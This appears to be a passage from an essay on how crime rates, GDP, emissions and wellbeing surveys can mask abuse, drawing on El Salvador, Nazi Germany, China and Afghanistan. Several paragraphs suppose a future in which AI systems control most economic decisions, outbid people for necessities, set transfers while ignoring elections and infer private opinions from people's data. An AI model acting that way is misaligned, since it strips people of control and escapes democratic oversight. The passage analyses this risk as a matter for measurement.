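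A panel of five international jurists concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Salvadoran authorities were committing crimes against humanity, including torture, murder and enforced disappearance. The panel cited 540 disappearances, according to the Due Process of Law Foundation's statement *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026). Amnesty International concluded more cautiously that the abuses could amount to such crimes. Groups like these may not be able to keep supplying the missing figures. Cristosal closed its Salvadoran offices in July 2025, after the arrest of its anti-corruption director, and at least 140 human rights defenders and journalists fled the country that year.

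### Does the fall in killings justify the arrests?

Bukele has replied to the human rights groups that they don't seem to regard "not being killed, raped, or assaulted" as human rights, as El Salvador in English reported in *El Salvador achieves record low homicides* (2025). He has a point, since the official count shows 1,065 fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2021. Even if every death on Socorro Jurídico's list was a killing by the state, that would be about 130 a year, far fewer than the lives apparently saved. Most Salvadorans seem to agree with him. He won 84 per cent of the vote in 2024 and had 83 per cent approval in a Gallup poll in January 2025, according to WBUR (2025). Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise him, but his real support would be below half only if a great many were hiding their views.

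This argument supports locking up gang members, but it is much weaker support for holding people for years without a hearing. Freeing someone who was never in a gang doesn't make the public less safe. A defender of the policy can reply that ordinary courts would also free guilty people, because gangs intimidate witnesses and evidence against any one member is often weak. The main question is how many guilty people the courts would free, and we can't answer it from the homicide rate. That rate would be about as low whether or not 8,000 innocent people were in prison.

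### The Philippine drug war

A total crime figure can hide even a rise in killings. Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in mid-2016 and ordered a violent campaign against drugs. Police statistics for his first months showed total recorded crime falling while recorded murders rose.

Total crime can fall while murders rise, because murders are a small share of the total. Suppose a country records 100,000 crimes a year, of which 2,000 are murders. If murders rise by half and all other crimes fall by a fifth, the new total is 3,000 + 78,400 = 81,400. Total crime has fallen by almost 19 per cent, although there are 1,000 more murders.

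The Philippine murder figures also missed many of the deaths. They included killings by unidentified gunmen, but when police shot suspects during drug operations, they typically said that the suspects had fought back, which would make the killings lawful. The government reported those deaths separately, and its count exceeded 6,200 by the end of Duterte's term in 2022. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court cited estimates of between 12,000 and 30,000 deaths linked to the campaign by March 2019. Still, someone who looked only at murders would have seen that something was wrong in the Philippines, whereas the murder figures in El Salvador were reassuring.

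### What would a fairer measure include?

An obvious improvement is to count every violent death, lawful or not, whoever caused it, and to publish the total alongside deaths in custody. This would close the gap in the Philippine murder figures and the smaller one in El Salvador's. It would not reveal wrongful imprisonment, because most people who are wrongly imprisoned survive.

In victimisation surveys, interviewers ask a sample of people what crimes they have suffered, so the results don't depend on whether those crimes were reported or recorded. They do depend on which crimes the interviewers ask about. The survey that Santos and colleagues used has questions about crimes against "you or someone in your household", and the same wording would work for arrest without a warrant or death in custody. Relatives could often answer for prisoners. With three or four people to a household, El Salvador's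 118,000 prisoners would come from roughly one household in fifteen, if no two came from the same one. That is more than twice the share that reported a street robbery, so an ordinary sample would be large enough to detect these households. Relatives would have to be willing to risk answering, and someone would have to work out which arrests were wrongful.

A list of harms doesn't show how much force a given reduction in crime is worth. Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Policing*, asked 1,035 American renters to choose repeatedly among hypothetical homes that differed in rent and in one other respect, such as the rate of violent crime or how often police used force. On average, the renters would pay $9 a month for one fewer violent crime a year per 10,000 residents, and $35 for one fewer use of force. They would therefore accept about four more violent crimes to avoid one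 use of force.

These prices can change whether hiring more police appears worthwhile. In Chicago, each additional officer on a tactical team prevented 0.0072 violent crimes per shift. At the renters' prices, that is worth about $600,000 a year, four times the officer's salary. But each additional officer also added 0.003 uses of force per shift. Holz and colleagues calculate that an officer is worth hiring only if they prevent at least five violent crimes per use of force, and the actual ratio was 2.3. The estimates are imprecise enough that the officer might still break even.

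The four-to-one ratio is an average for American renters, and Salvadorans in 2015 might have chosen very differently. A larger problem is that, under any fixed ratio, a big enough fall in crime can offset any amount of abuse. People who never expect to be a target may also give abuse little weight.

The legal scholars Kleinfeld and Dancig-Rosenberg try to avoid both problems. In *Social Trust in Criminal Justice*, they propose judging a justice system by how much its actions raise or lower people's trust in the system itself, in government generally, and in one another after a crime. They suggest, for example, surveying victims, witnesses and even offenders after each contact with the system. An arrest that counts as a success under an arrest-rate measure could then count as a failure if it left the suspect and the neighbours trusting the police less.

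Average trust, like average life satisfaction, can hide a minority's low scores. Kleinfeld and Dancig-Rosenberg accept this and want to know how trust is distributed, especially when a minority is alienated. They also rule out show trials and scapegoating, even where these would increase trust. In El Salvador, the national average might well have been high. Their proposal would work there only if interviewers could reach the prisoners, many of whom can't speak to their families. Someone would still have to examine the trials, because trust can't show that they were fair.

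### What a low crime rate establishes

A low homicide rate is good evidence that private killing is rare, particularly when a household survey also shows less violent crime. Murders are harder to overlook than thefts because they leave a body or a missing person. When the rate is low, a gang war or an armed revolt is unlikely, and people can often go to work or visit relatives without much fear of being murdered. According to El Salvador's official figures, a resident's yearly chance of becoming a homicide victim fell from about one in 970 in 2015 to one in 77,000 in 2025. Even if the true figure for 2025 were several times the official one, residents would still be much safer from other citizens than they were in 2015.

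## Would GDP or emissions reveal that people are being harmed?

GDP and carbon emissions reflect much more of what people do than the crime rate does, since nearly everyone works, buys things and uses energy. That makes them harder to improve by redefining a category. Some governments have inflated GDP or falsified pollution data, but even honestly reported figures can look good while people suffer serious harm.

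### What GDP adds up

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The usual formula is

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M),$$

where $C$ is household consumption, $I$ is investment, $G$ is what the government spends on goods and services, and $X - M$ is exports minus imports. Adding up the incomes that people and firms earn from production, mainly wages and profits, gives the same total.

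Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. A prison adds to GDP its guards' wages, food and electricity, and the wear on its buildings, whether the prisoners are guilty or innocent. A surveillance system counts as investment when the police buy it. Income support isn't counted because it is a transfer from one person to another, so it affects GDP only when the recipients spend it.

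Suppose each of the 50,000 people in the imagined country who lost their income support had received $10,000 a year and spent all of it. Their consumption falls by $500 million. If the government spends the savings on detention centres and guards, $G$ rises by $500 million and GDP stays roughly the same.

Whether coercion raises GDP depends partly on what people would otherwise be doing. Hiring unemployed people as guards increases GDP by their wages. Hiring bakers as guards at their old wages leaves GDP about the same, even though there is more guarding and less bread. Forced labour can raise GDP more directly, because statisticians count the workers' output at its price, however little the workers earn. GDP leaves out leisure and unpaid childcare because they have no price, so it also rises if a government makes parents leave their children and work in a factory.

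Coercion also has economic costs. Skilled people emigrate, and doctors whom the state bars from practising no longer treat patients. But if the victims are a small minority, growth elsewhere can easily hide the loss in the total.

### Germany from 1933 to 1937

Nazi Germany had one of the most admired economic recoveries of the 1930s. Spoerer and Streb (2013) report in *Guns and Butter* that 7.6 million people, close to a quarter of the labour force, were out of work in the winter of 1932–33. By 1936 the country had full employment.

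The economic historians Baten and Wagner (2002), in *Autarchy, Market Disintegration, and Health*, compared this recovery with data on health. Real GDP grew by about 55 per cent between 1933 and 1937, but private consumption grew by only 19 per cent, because much of the extra output was military equipment. Consumption's share of GDP therefore fell by almost a quarter. In 1937 the state spent 13.7 billion Reichsmarks on armaments, at 1928 prices, and 50 million on public health departments. Over roughly the same period, death rates rose in most age groups:

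| Age | Change, 1932 to 1937 | Deaths per 100,000, 1932 | Deaths per 100,000, 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 (per 100,000 live births) | −19% | 7,918 | 6,436 |
| 1–5 | +3% | 450 | 465 |
| 5–15 | +14% | 140 | 159 |
| 15–30 | −2% | 266 | 261 |
| 30–45 | +1% | 398 | 402 |
| 45–60 | +1% | 1,039 | 1,054 |
| 60 and over | +3% | 5,363 | 5,525 |

In England and Wales, by contrast, death rates fell by 7 per cent for children aged 5 to 9 and by 18 per cent for those aged 10 to 14. Children's heights are also a sign of how well they are eating. In Stuttgart and Leipzig, the two German cities with surviving data, heights rose quickly in the 1920s but stopped rising or fell in the 1930s, while children in Leeds kept getting taller.

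Baten and Wagner mainly blame a shortage of protein. The regime wanted Germany to be self-sufficient in a war, and used scarce foreign currency to import raw materials for armaments instead of Danish cattle. It also held down some food prices, so farmers ate more of their own produce or sold it on the black market. Across 66 regions, mortality rose most where an unskilled worker's wage bought less beef than before. Each percentage point of lost purchasing power went with a rise in mortality about half a point greater, after allowing for changes in the birth rate and for unemployment in 1933.

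Starting from 1932 makes the deterioration look worse, because Germany's overall death rate that year, 10.8 per 1,000, was the lowest between 1928 and 1939. The 1937 rate of 11.7 was almost the same as the 1928 rate of 11.6. Some of the increase may therefore have been a return to normal after an unusually healthy year, although the average death rate of 20 European countries fell by 8 per cent between 1928 and 1937. Baten and Wagner acknowledge that the overall death rate in England and Wales did not improve, even though most age groups there did.

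Spoerer and Streb explain that historians who compare living standards in the late 1930s with those in 1932 tend to judge Nazi policy a success, while those who compare them with the late 1920s are much more critical. The Depression was at its worst in 1932, but deaths were at their lowest, so using that year as the baseline makes the economic record look better and the health record look worse.

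Diet may also explain less of the rise in child deaths than Baten and Wagner suggest. Diphtheria was the leading cause of death in Germany between the ages of one and fifteen, and its death rate in the whole population rose from 6.1 to 9.6 per 100,000 between 1932 and 1937. Cases had been rising since the mid-1920s, and the authorities were slow to vaccinate. In the United States, which vaccinated earlier, the rate fell from 4.4 to 2.0.

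Scholars have long disputed whether Germans were consuming less at all. The economist Burton Klein argued in 1958 that civilian consumption had regained or passed its earlier peak by 1937. But spending can recover without people getting what they want. The government made manufacturers mix expensive butter into cheap margarine, for example, which made margarine less affordable for the poor. *Feast or famine*, a study of 4,376 household budgets from 1927 and 1937, estimates that price controls left the average working-class household worse off by the equivalent of 7 per cent of its disposable income, by forcing it to buy things it would not have chosen.

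There is strong evidence that Germans' health failed to improve along with output, and weaker evidence that economic policy made it much worse. Either finding is enough to show that GDP was a poor measure of how people were doing.

More seriously, the death rates didn't reveal the persecution. By 1937 the regime had taken citizenship from Jews, driven many from their professions and sent political opponents to camps. Yet Baten and Wagner judge that persecution before 1938 was demographically too small to explain the rise in deaths, and in their regional analysis the Jewish share of the population was not significantly associated with that rise. Mortality was a better indicator than GDP of how the general population was living, but it would not have revealed what was happening to a minority.

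### GDP in an economy run by AI

German industry in the 1930s still needed German workers, whereas AI systems could do most of the work in a future that Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. People stay well off in this future, and perhaps become richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. People live on investments, government transfers or a universal basic income, and AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people.

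Suppose GDP doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Labour income falls by a third, from 60 to 40. All other income, mostly profits, rises from 40 to 160.

| | Before | After | After, with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Labour's share of GDP | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Labour income | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Transfers to workers | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 40 | 60 |
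| Other income, after paying for transfers | 40 | 160 | 140 |

GDP would have to triple just to keep labour income where it was. If GDP grew 5 per cent a year, every annual report would show strong growth, but after about 14 years GDP would only have doubled.

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. This happens in the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), because AI makes output grow faster than pay. Wages fall in the model only if AI replaces workers more easily than existing estimates suggest, as they do in the extreme case where AI is a perfect substitute for workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also finds that more automation can raise average wages as the labour share drops, but it predicts that inequality will increase because a small part of the population owns most capital. These arguments are reasonable for the next few years,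 but they are less reassuring about an AI-run order, where AI could come close to being a perfect substitute.

The US labour share has probably fallen already, although Kulveit and colleagues treat it as stable. *Resolving the automation paradox* reports a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses another official series, which has fallen by about 19 per cent since its 1960 peak. These declines happened without a catastrophe, so a moderate further decline would be a weak warning sign.

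Median household consumption would be more informative. In the second column of the table, a typical family living on wages would have to spend less, so the median would fall. Mean consumption might keep rising because owners of capital could spend far more. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* suggests watching for "Ghost GDP", which it measures as the gap between growth in real GDP and growth in real personal income, and finds that this gap has widened in the United States since 2020. But personal income in the US accounts includes government benefits and dividends, so the gap could close without workers earning more.

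The prices of necessities matter most in what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. An overall inflation rate could miss this. Suppose the average household spends half its budget on food, rent and energy. If those prices rise by half and all other prices fall by half, its cost of living doesn't change:

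$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.$$

For a poor household that spends 80 per cent of its budget on necessities, the result is $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.3$, a 30 per cent increase.

With these companion figures, statisticians would probably notice if an AI-run economy was making people poor, but they could still miss a loss of influence. In the last column of the table, a transfer of 20, or an eighth of other income, restores workers' previous income. If the government distributes it sensibly and keeps necessities affordable, median consumption stays steady. But a third of workers' income now depends on whoever sets the transfer, and a strike would no longer give them much leverage.

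The labour share would still be 20 per cent, which would show that people depend on transfers but not who controls them. Two countries could have the same labour share, median consumption and food prices even if voters in one set the transfers and could redirect the AI systems, while in the other the systems set the transfers and ignored elections.

### Why emissions can fall

Energy economists often break carbon dioxide emissions into four factors, using a formula named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

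$$\text{CO}_2 = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{person}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\text{CO}_2}{\text{energy}}.$$

If other factors stay the same, a 20 per cent fall in either population or the carbon emitted per unit of energy cuts emissions by 20 per cent. A famine lowers population, while replacing coal with wind power lowers the carbon emitted per unit of energy. Someone who sees only total emissions can't tell which has happened.

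Publishing all four factors would expose a famine or an economic collapse, but it would not always show whether people are being harmed. Energy use per unit of GDP falls both when people insulate their homes and when they turn off the heating and sit in the cold. Sitting in the cold lowers GDP by little more than the value of the fuel they no longer buy.

The most extreme example of carbon dioxide falling because of human suffering may be the aftermath of European contact with the Americas. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined published estimates of how many people lived there in 1492, how much land each person used and how many died. Their central estimate is that 60.5 million people lived there and 90 per cent of them died over the next century, mainly in epidemics. Vegetation then grew back on about 56 million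 hectares of abandoned land and absorbed 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon. That would have lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide by 3.5 parts per million (ppm), with an interquartile range of 2.3 to 5.1. After including land-use changes elsewhere and carbon-cycle feedbacks, they attribute about 5 ppm to carbon uptake by land, roughly half to two-thirds of the decline recorded in Antarctic ice.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much land each person farmed. An earlier model with 0.18 hectares per person produced almost no carbon uptake, while another with 6.25 hectares produced 40 billion tonnes. Koch and colleagues used 1.04 hectares.

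The ice record is also in dispute. One Antarctic core shows a sharp drop in carbon dioxide around 1610, which some researchers had linked to the deaths. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a different core, which do not show the drop. King and colleagues think the drop may come from a few faulty values. They found a gradual fall of about 0.5 ppm per decade between 1516 and 1670. This still fits large-scale abandonment of farmland, but only in models where people had used about seven hectares each, far more than Koch and colleagues assumed. They also say natural cooling may have caused part of the decline.

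The mass deaths probably contributed, though how much is not well known. Koch's central estimate of 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon is less than the world now emits from fossil fuels in a year, so the loss of more than 50 million people would look modest on a modern emissions chart.

### Blackouts and cold homes in China

Chinese local governments have twice caused hardship to meet environmental targets. The first target was to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20 per cent between 2006 and 2010. With months to go, Anping County in Hebei province cut off electricity to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours in every three days (Watts, 2010, *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency*). At least two hospitals lost power, and food rotted in fridges. Lelyveld (2010), in *China Cuts to Save Energy*, reported that the county also turned off water pumps, and that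 a senior planning official said six or seven provinces had used measures such as arbitrary power cuts.

Cutting power to homes is an effective way to improve this ratio, because it saves energy without reducing GDP much. Some of the savings may not have been real, since a woman in Anping who sold diesel generators told Watts that local factories were buying plenty of them.

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy Conservation Targets by Region* (2011) reported a 19.1 per cent reduction over the five years and declared the target met. Shine's *China more energy efficient* (2011) reported that total energy use rose by 5.9 per cent in 2010 alone, and attributed part of that year's efficiency gain to local governments shutting down industrial capacity. The household blackouts probably contributed little to the national result, though nobody seems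 to have calculated how much. The national figure did not distinguish energy saved by blackouts from energy saved by better factories.

In the second case, the government told 28 northern cities in 2017 to reduce fine particle pollution (PM2.5) by at least 15 per cent, mainly by replacing the coal stoves that heated about 3 million households. *China's U-turn on coal heating* (Wyns and Wecker, 2017) describes how new gas pipes were unfinished and gas ran short when winter arrived. Pupils at a primary school in Hebei had lessons outdoors in freezing weather after workers dismantled its coal stoves, according to Caixin's *Drive for Clean Air Creates 'Chaos,' Leaves Thousands Shivering* (2017). Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that a hospital also struggled to keep warm.

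Air pollution fell sharply in those months. Greenpeace East Asia (2018) calculated that PM2.5 in the 28 cities was 33.1 per cent lower in the last quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. Shine's *China sees fast PM2.5 reduction in 2017* (2018) reported that Beijing's average for the year was 58 micrograms per cubic metre, just inside its target of about 60. But the pressure to clean the air had displaced some of the harm from people's lungs, which the target covered indirectly, to the temperature of their homes, which it did not cover.

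In both cases the central government intervened after reports of the hardship spread. The efficiency and pollution figures gave it no reason to intervene. It criticised the blackouts in Anping, and the county ended them and apologised. In December 2017 the environment ministry allowed households to burn coal again where the new heating wasn't ready.

A slower version of the problem was continuing in January 2026. Pekingnology's *Hebei's Villages Are Freezing* (2026), which includes a translated investigation by the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, contrasts Beijing's air quality, now good or moderate on 95.3 per cent of days, with Hebei villages where residents can no longer afford gas because subsidies have shrunk. In one village, keeping a home warm for the winter cost 5,000 to 6,000 yuan, while an elderly couple might receive about 8,000 yuan a year from their land and pensions. One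 resident there kept her home at 11.9°C. In another village of about 500 households, more than half had barely turned on their heating.

Local officials were inspecting these homes the whole time. One village head patrolled for two or three hours a day looking for coal smoke, because the county would discipline the village's Party secretary if a household burned coal and the village failed to report it. Another official's safety checklist covered the boiler's wiring and gas alarm, but not whether anyone used the boiler. Some Chinese news reports about the cold homes later disappeared from the internet.

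The policy may still have done more good than harm. *Trade-offs between cold protection and air pollution–induced mortality of China's heating policy* cites estimates that pollution from winter heating reduced life expectancy in northern China by a total of 2.5 to 3.7 billion years. Villagers breathe the cleaner air too, and one told AFP, in a report carried by Arab News, that there was "not one person that doesn't like it". But he also said that ordinary people couldn't afford the heating. A better subsidy could have kept most of the health benefits without leaving old people in the cold, but officials couldn't tell from the pollution data that they needed one.

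### What GDP and emissions detect well

GDP is useful for detecting a general collapse in production. The Depression was obvious in Germany's output before 1933, and a war or a severe energy shortage would usually be obvious too. If GDP drops by a fifth in an economy that depends on people's work, households will probably suffer, so a sudden fall deserves immediate attention. GDP also indicates what a country could afford. If output has doubled and hospitals are still closing for lack of money, the government can't plausibly blame national poverty.

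Emissions inventories measure a country's contribution to climate change, which surveys of living conditions can't do. A sharp drop in emissions that new power plants or better equipment can't explain is also a reason to check for shutdowns and unheated homes. In Hebei, a few hundred thermometers in randomly chosen village houses, along with counts of disconnections and winter deaths, would have shown at little cost whether homes had clean heating or no heating.

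## Would wellbeing surveys reveal a mistreated minority or a frightened majority?

Officials in Hebei could read the air-quality figures all winter without learning that villagers were cold. A survey that asks people how their lives are going can detect harms that nobody anticipated, since lost benefits, a cold house or a son in prison could all lower someone's answer. But this works only if interviewers reach the people who are suffering and those people answer honestly.

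### How a country gets its score

The best-known international ranking, the World Happiness Report, relies on a single question. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder on which the top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and the bottom, 0, is the worst, and to say which step they stand on now. The answer, called a *life evaluation*, is steadier than answers about emotions, such as whether someone worried a lot yesterday. The polling company Gallup puts the question to about 1,000 people a year in most countries, by telephone or face to face. Analysts weight the answers to represent the population, then average them over three years.

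Suppose that 2 per cent of a country's people fall from 6 to 0 and nobody else's life changes. The mean drops by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.2, the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is

$$1.96 \times \frac{2.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.14.$$

One year's survey therefore can't reliably distinguish this disaster from sampling error. Comparing two years is harder still, because both figures contain error, which makes the margin for the difference 0.19. Pooling three years of answers cuts that margin to 0.11, giving analysts a little better than an even chance of detecting the fall. But they would need three full years of data from after the disaster, because the three-year average would drop by only 0.04 in the first year. The real margins are somewhat wider because weighting adds error, which Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* includes a correction for.

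Analysts would learn much more from the same 1,000 interviews if they looked at the bottom of the ladder. If 1 per cent of people normally answer 0, about 10 respondents would do so before the disaster and about 30 afterwards, a jump that chance would rarely produce. The jump is hard to detect in the mean because the other answers vary so much. A statistical office could publish the share of people at 0 or 1 every year at almost no cost, although that figure wouldn't explain why they were there.

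### People whom the interviewers never visit

Looking at the bottom of the ladder helps only if the victims are in the sampling frame, the list of people or households from which a survey draws its respondents. Gallup covers the civilian population living outside institutions, so it does not interview prisoners. If the 2 per cent in the example are in prison, and were average before their arrest, the mean does not move at all. If they were already unhappy, it rises. Take a country with a mean of 6 that imprisons 2 per cent of its people, all of whom had answered 4. The mean for everyone else is

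$$\frac{6 - 0.02 \times 4}{0.98} \approx 6.04.$$

The survey still covers the prisoners' families, whose scores may fall. But if each prisoner has three relatives whose scores drop by one point, the mean falls by only about 0.06, well within the margin of error.

In *Invisible Men*, the sociologist Becky Pettit showed that US household surveys exaggerated Black Americans' progress in education and employment because they left out prisoners, who included so many young Black men with little schooling. Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, notes that household surveys in poorer countries leave out homeless people, nomads and people in institutions by design, and in practice reach too few people in slums, dangerous areas and unstable households. He estimates that surveys miss 250 million people worldwide, about 3.5 per cent of the world's population at the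 time. His earlier estimate, in *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals*, was 300 to 350 million. Both figures are rough, because the reasons surveys miss these people also prevent a precise count.

Surveys can also leave out whole regions. According to Pew Research Center (2023), the Chinese General Social Survey covered every province in 2010, but its rounds from 2013 to 2018 left out Hainan, Tibet and Xinjiang, and still covered 97 per cent of China's adults. That coverage is enough for most purposes, but the survey could not have registered the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, which the authorities there carried out on a huge scale from 2017. The margin of error doesn't reflect the gap either, because it covers only random variation in who is selected from the people who could have been sampled. Gallup also skips areas that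 are unsafe for its interviewers, and in Cuba in 2006 it sampled only Havana and Santiago.

### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means saying something other than what one thinks, in public or to an interviewer. It can shift a national average far more than a small minority's suffering does, because its effect grows with the number of people who are afraid. If 30 per cent of respondents add one point to their answer out of caution, the mean rises by 0.3, more than twice the fall in the example.

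Most of the research on this concerns approval of the government, since that is the dangerous question in a dictatorship. The usual method is a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. It might work like this:

1. Researchers divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500.
2. People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and report only *how many* are true of them. The average is 1.4.
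3. People in the other group see the same three statements plus "I support the government". Their average is 2.0.
4. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.6 must come from the added statement, so about 60 per cent of people support the government.

If 85 per cent say yes when asked directly, 25 per cent of the population seem to be hiding their opinion. No individual has revealed theirs, because a person who answers "two" might or might not be counting the government.

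The method is imprecise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 60 per cent is about 12 points, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to all 1,000 people. The method also fails to protect opponents of the government for whom none of the harmless statements is true, since they would have to answer "zero" to be honest. Finally, people may count less carefully when a list is longer, which would make support look lower than it is.

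Researchers can test for careless counting with a *placebo list*, which adds a harmless statement whose true frequency they know. If 70 per cent of people own a bicycle but the list experiment gives 55 per cent, the method underestimates by 15 points. If it underestimates political support by as much, real support is nearer 75 per cent than 60, and careless counting explains most of the apparent fear.

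### Are Russians and Chinese hiding their opinions?

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports on surveys from early 2015 that asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Only some respondents saw a list that included Vladimir Putin. The difference between the groups' answers implied that about 80 per cent supported him, compared with 87 per cent who said so when asked directly, suggesting that his popularity was mostly real.

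The same researchers tried again between late 2020 and mid-2022, a period that included the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Taken at face value, the new lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls. But *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports that placebo lists also came out too low. The researchers tentatively concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. In 2024 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, still found approval of 85 to 87 per cent, according to IStories (2024).

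For China, the estimates of hidden opposition are larger. Carter, Carter and Schick ran two surveys for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50 to 70 per cent. The list experiments also suggested that fear deters about 40 per cent of citizens from protesting. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) made the same comparison in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* and estimated that 16 to 22 per cent of Chinese respondents were censoring themselves.

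Carter, Carter and Schick regard their estimate of 50 to 70 per cent support as an upper bound, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust even a list experiment. However, if Chinese respondents undercount items on long lists, as Russians seem to, true support would be higher than the estimate. We don't know which bias is larger. An earlier list experiment, which Wenfang Tang included in China's 2012–13 World Values Survey, found only 4 percentage points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. That survey used face-to-face interviews with a national sample, so either fear has grown since or the difference in methods affected the results.

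Researchers can also look for fear by checking who refuses to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) found that in many authoritarian countries people skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, which is some evidence against widespread fear. Skipping was more common in countries with no electoral competition for the top office. But refusing to answer can look suspicious, so a frightened person might find it safer to say "very satisfied". The two methods also disagree about who is afraid in China. Robinson and Tannenberg found most self-censorship among the young, urban and wealthy, while *In Search of Self-Censorship* found more reticence among older people and lower- and middle-class people. Both found that women held back more than men.

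Fear probably distorts life evaluations less than it distorts approval ratings. The ladder question does not mention the government, and people can be unhappy for many reasons that no official would punish. Fear could distort life evaluations more in an AI-run order if respondents believed the system collecting their answers also decided their benefits. A list experiment might not reassure them. It works only if people believe the authorities can't work out their individual opinions, and an AI system with access to their messages and purchases might be able to do that without the survey.

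Even a perfect list experiment would reveal only what people privately think. If state media have persuaded them that the detainees are all terrorists, they can support the government sincerely.

### Good scores in repressive states

Some repressive states score as well as democracies in the 2026 ranking, which Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) present in *International evidence on happiness and social media*. The scores are averages for 2023 to 2025:

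| Repressive state | Score | Democracy with a similar score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6.82 | Czechia | 6.82 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.82 | United States | 6.82 |
| El Salvador | 6.58 | Italy | 6.57 |
| Nicaragua | 6.30 | Chile | 6.30 |
| China | 6.07 | South Korea | 6.04 |
| Russia | 5.83 | Bolivia | 5.84 |

China and Nicaragua are also among the countries whose scores have risen most since 2006–2010.

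Leaving prisoners out of the survey doesn't explain these results. El Salvador has nearly 2 per cent of its people in prison, but even if Gallup had interviewed all of them and every one had answered 0, the national score would have fallen by less than 0.2. Fear may explain part of the scores, though I doubt it is the main reason in the Gulf states, which are rich and have little street crime. I expect most Saudis who say their lives are going fairly well mean it.

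Helliwell and colleagues use six variables to explain more than three-quarters of the variation in life evaluations between countries and years. These include GDP per person and the share of people satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Doubling GDP per person is associated with a rise of about 0.21 in the life evaluation score, and a fall of 13 percentage points in the share satisfied with their freedom is associated with an equal drop. These are correlations, and they warn against reading too much into them. Still, an AI-run order that doubled incomes while taking away a good deal of freedom might well keep the same score. The freedom variable also comes from survey answers, so fear and propaganda can distort it as they can distort life evaluations.

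### Afghanistan

Afghanistan shows that life evaluations can register a disaster. Its score of 1.45 is the lowest of the 147 countries, 1.8 points below the next lowest and almost 2.7 points below its own score in the 2013 report. The Taliban retook power in 2021, banned girls from secondary school and barred women from most jobs, and the economy collapsed. Afghans' answers show that fear does not always make people claim to be content.

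The average for Afghan women is 1.26. If women are half the sample, the average for men must be about 1.63. The gap of 0.37 is small compared with how far both averages have fallen, so most of the low score reflects hardships that men share, such as poverty, and perhaps men's distress over what has happened to their wives and daughters. A government that imposed the same rules on women while keeping the economy growing would probably have a much better score.

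Other disasters have had less effect on the figures. The average for the State of Palestine, 4.69, was higher than India's, although war destroyed much of Gaza during those years. Helliwell and colleagues note that the effect of a cataclysm depends on when the interviews took place, and that averaging over three years mutes it. The 2021 edition of the World Happiness Report found an "astonishing stability" in life evaluations during the COVID-19 pandemic and attributed it to an outbreak of kindness and to video calls. That explanation may be right, but it still means that millions of deaths and the closure of much of ordinary life barely moved the averages.

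### Getting used to it

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who have been deprived for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have and learn to take pleasure in small things. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widowers reported poor health far more often than widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier and thought they had learned to expect less. He concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not only by how they feel about it.

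The ladder question is vulnerable to this because it asks people to compare their life with the best one possible *for them*. A woman who has given up hoping to be a doctor may now place herself higher on the ladder, though nothing in her life has improved. She isn't lying, so a list experiment would not help. If the 2 per cent who fell from 6 to 0 in the earlier example gradually climbed back to 4 in this way, the drop in the national mean would shrink from 0.12 to 0.04.

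Some philosophers think Sen's argument, or at least the way people use it, is condescending. Serene Khader argues that what outsiders take for acceptance is often a compromise. A woman may obey a rule she thinks is unjust because her income depends on it, and if you asked her about the rule itself, she would say it was unjust. Letting officials decide that poor people are wrong about their own lives is also dangerous. And adaptation has limits, since Afghan women's scores were still close to zero several years after the Taliban returned.

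I think Sen's critics are right that we shouldn't dismiss what people say about their lives, but that does little to make a high average proof that all is well. People's adaptation to bad conditions makes a contented answer weaker evidence, but leaves a miserable answer about as alarming as before. Adaptation is also a bigger problem when people permanently lose influence than when they suddenly lose income, because those born after the change would have no memory of anything else and might never think of a government that answers to them as part of the best possible life.

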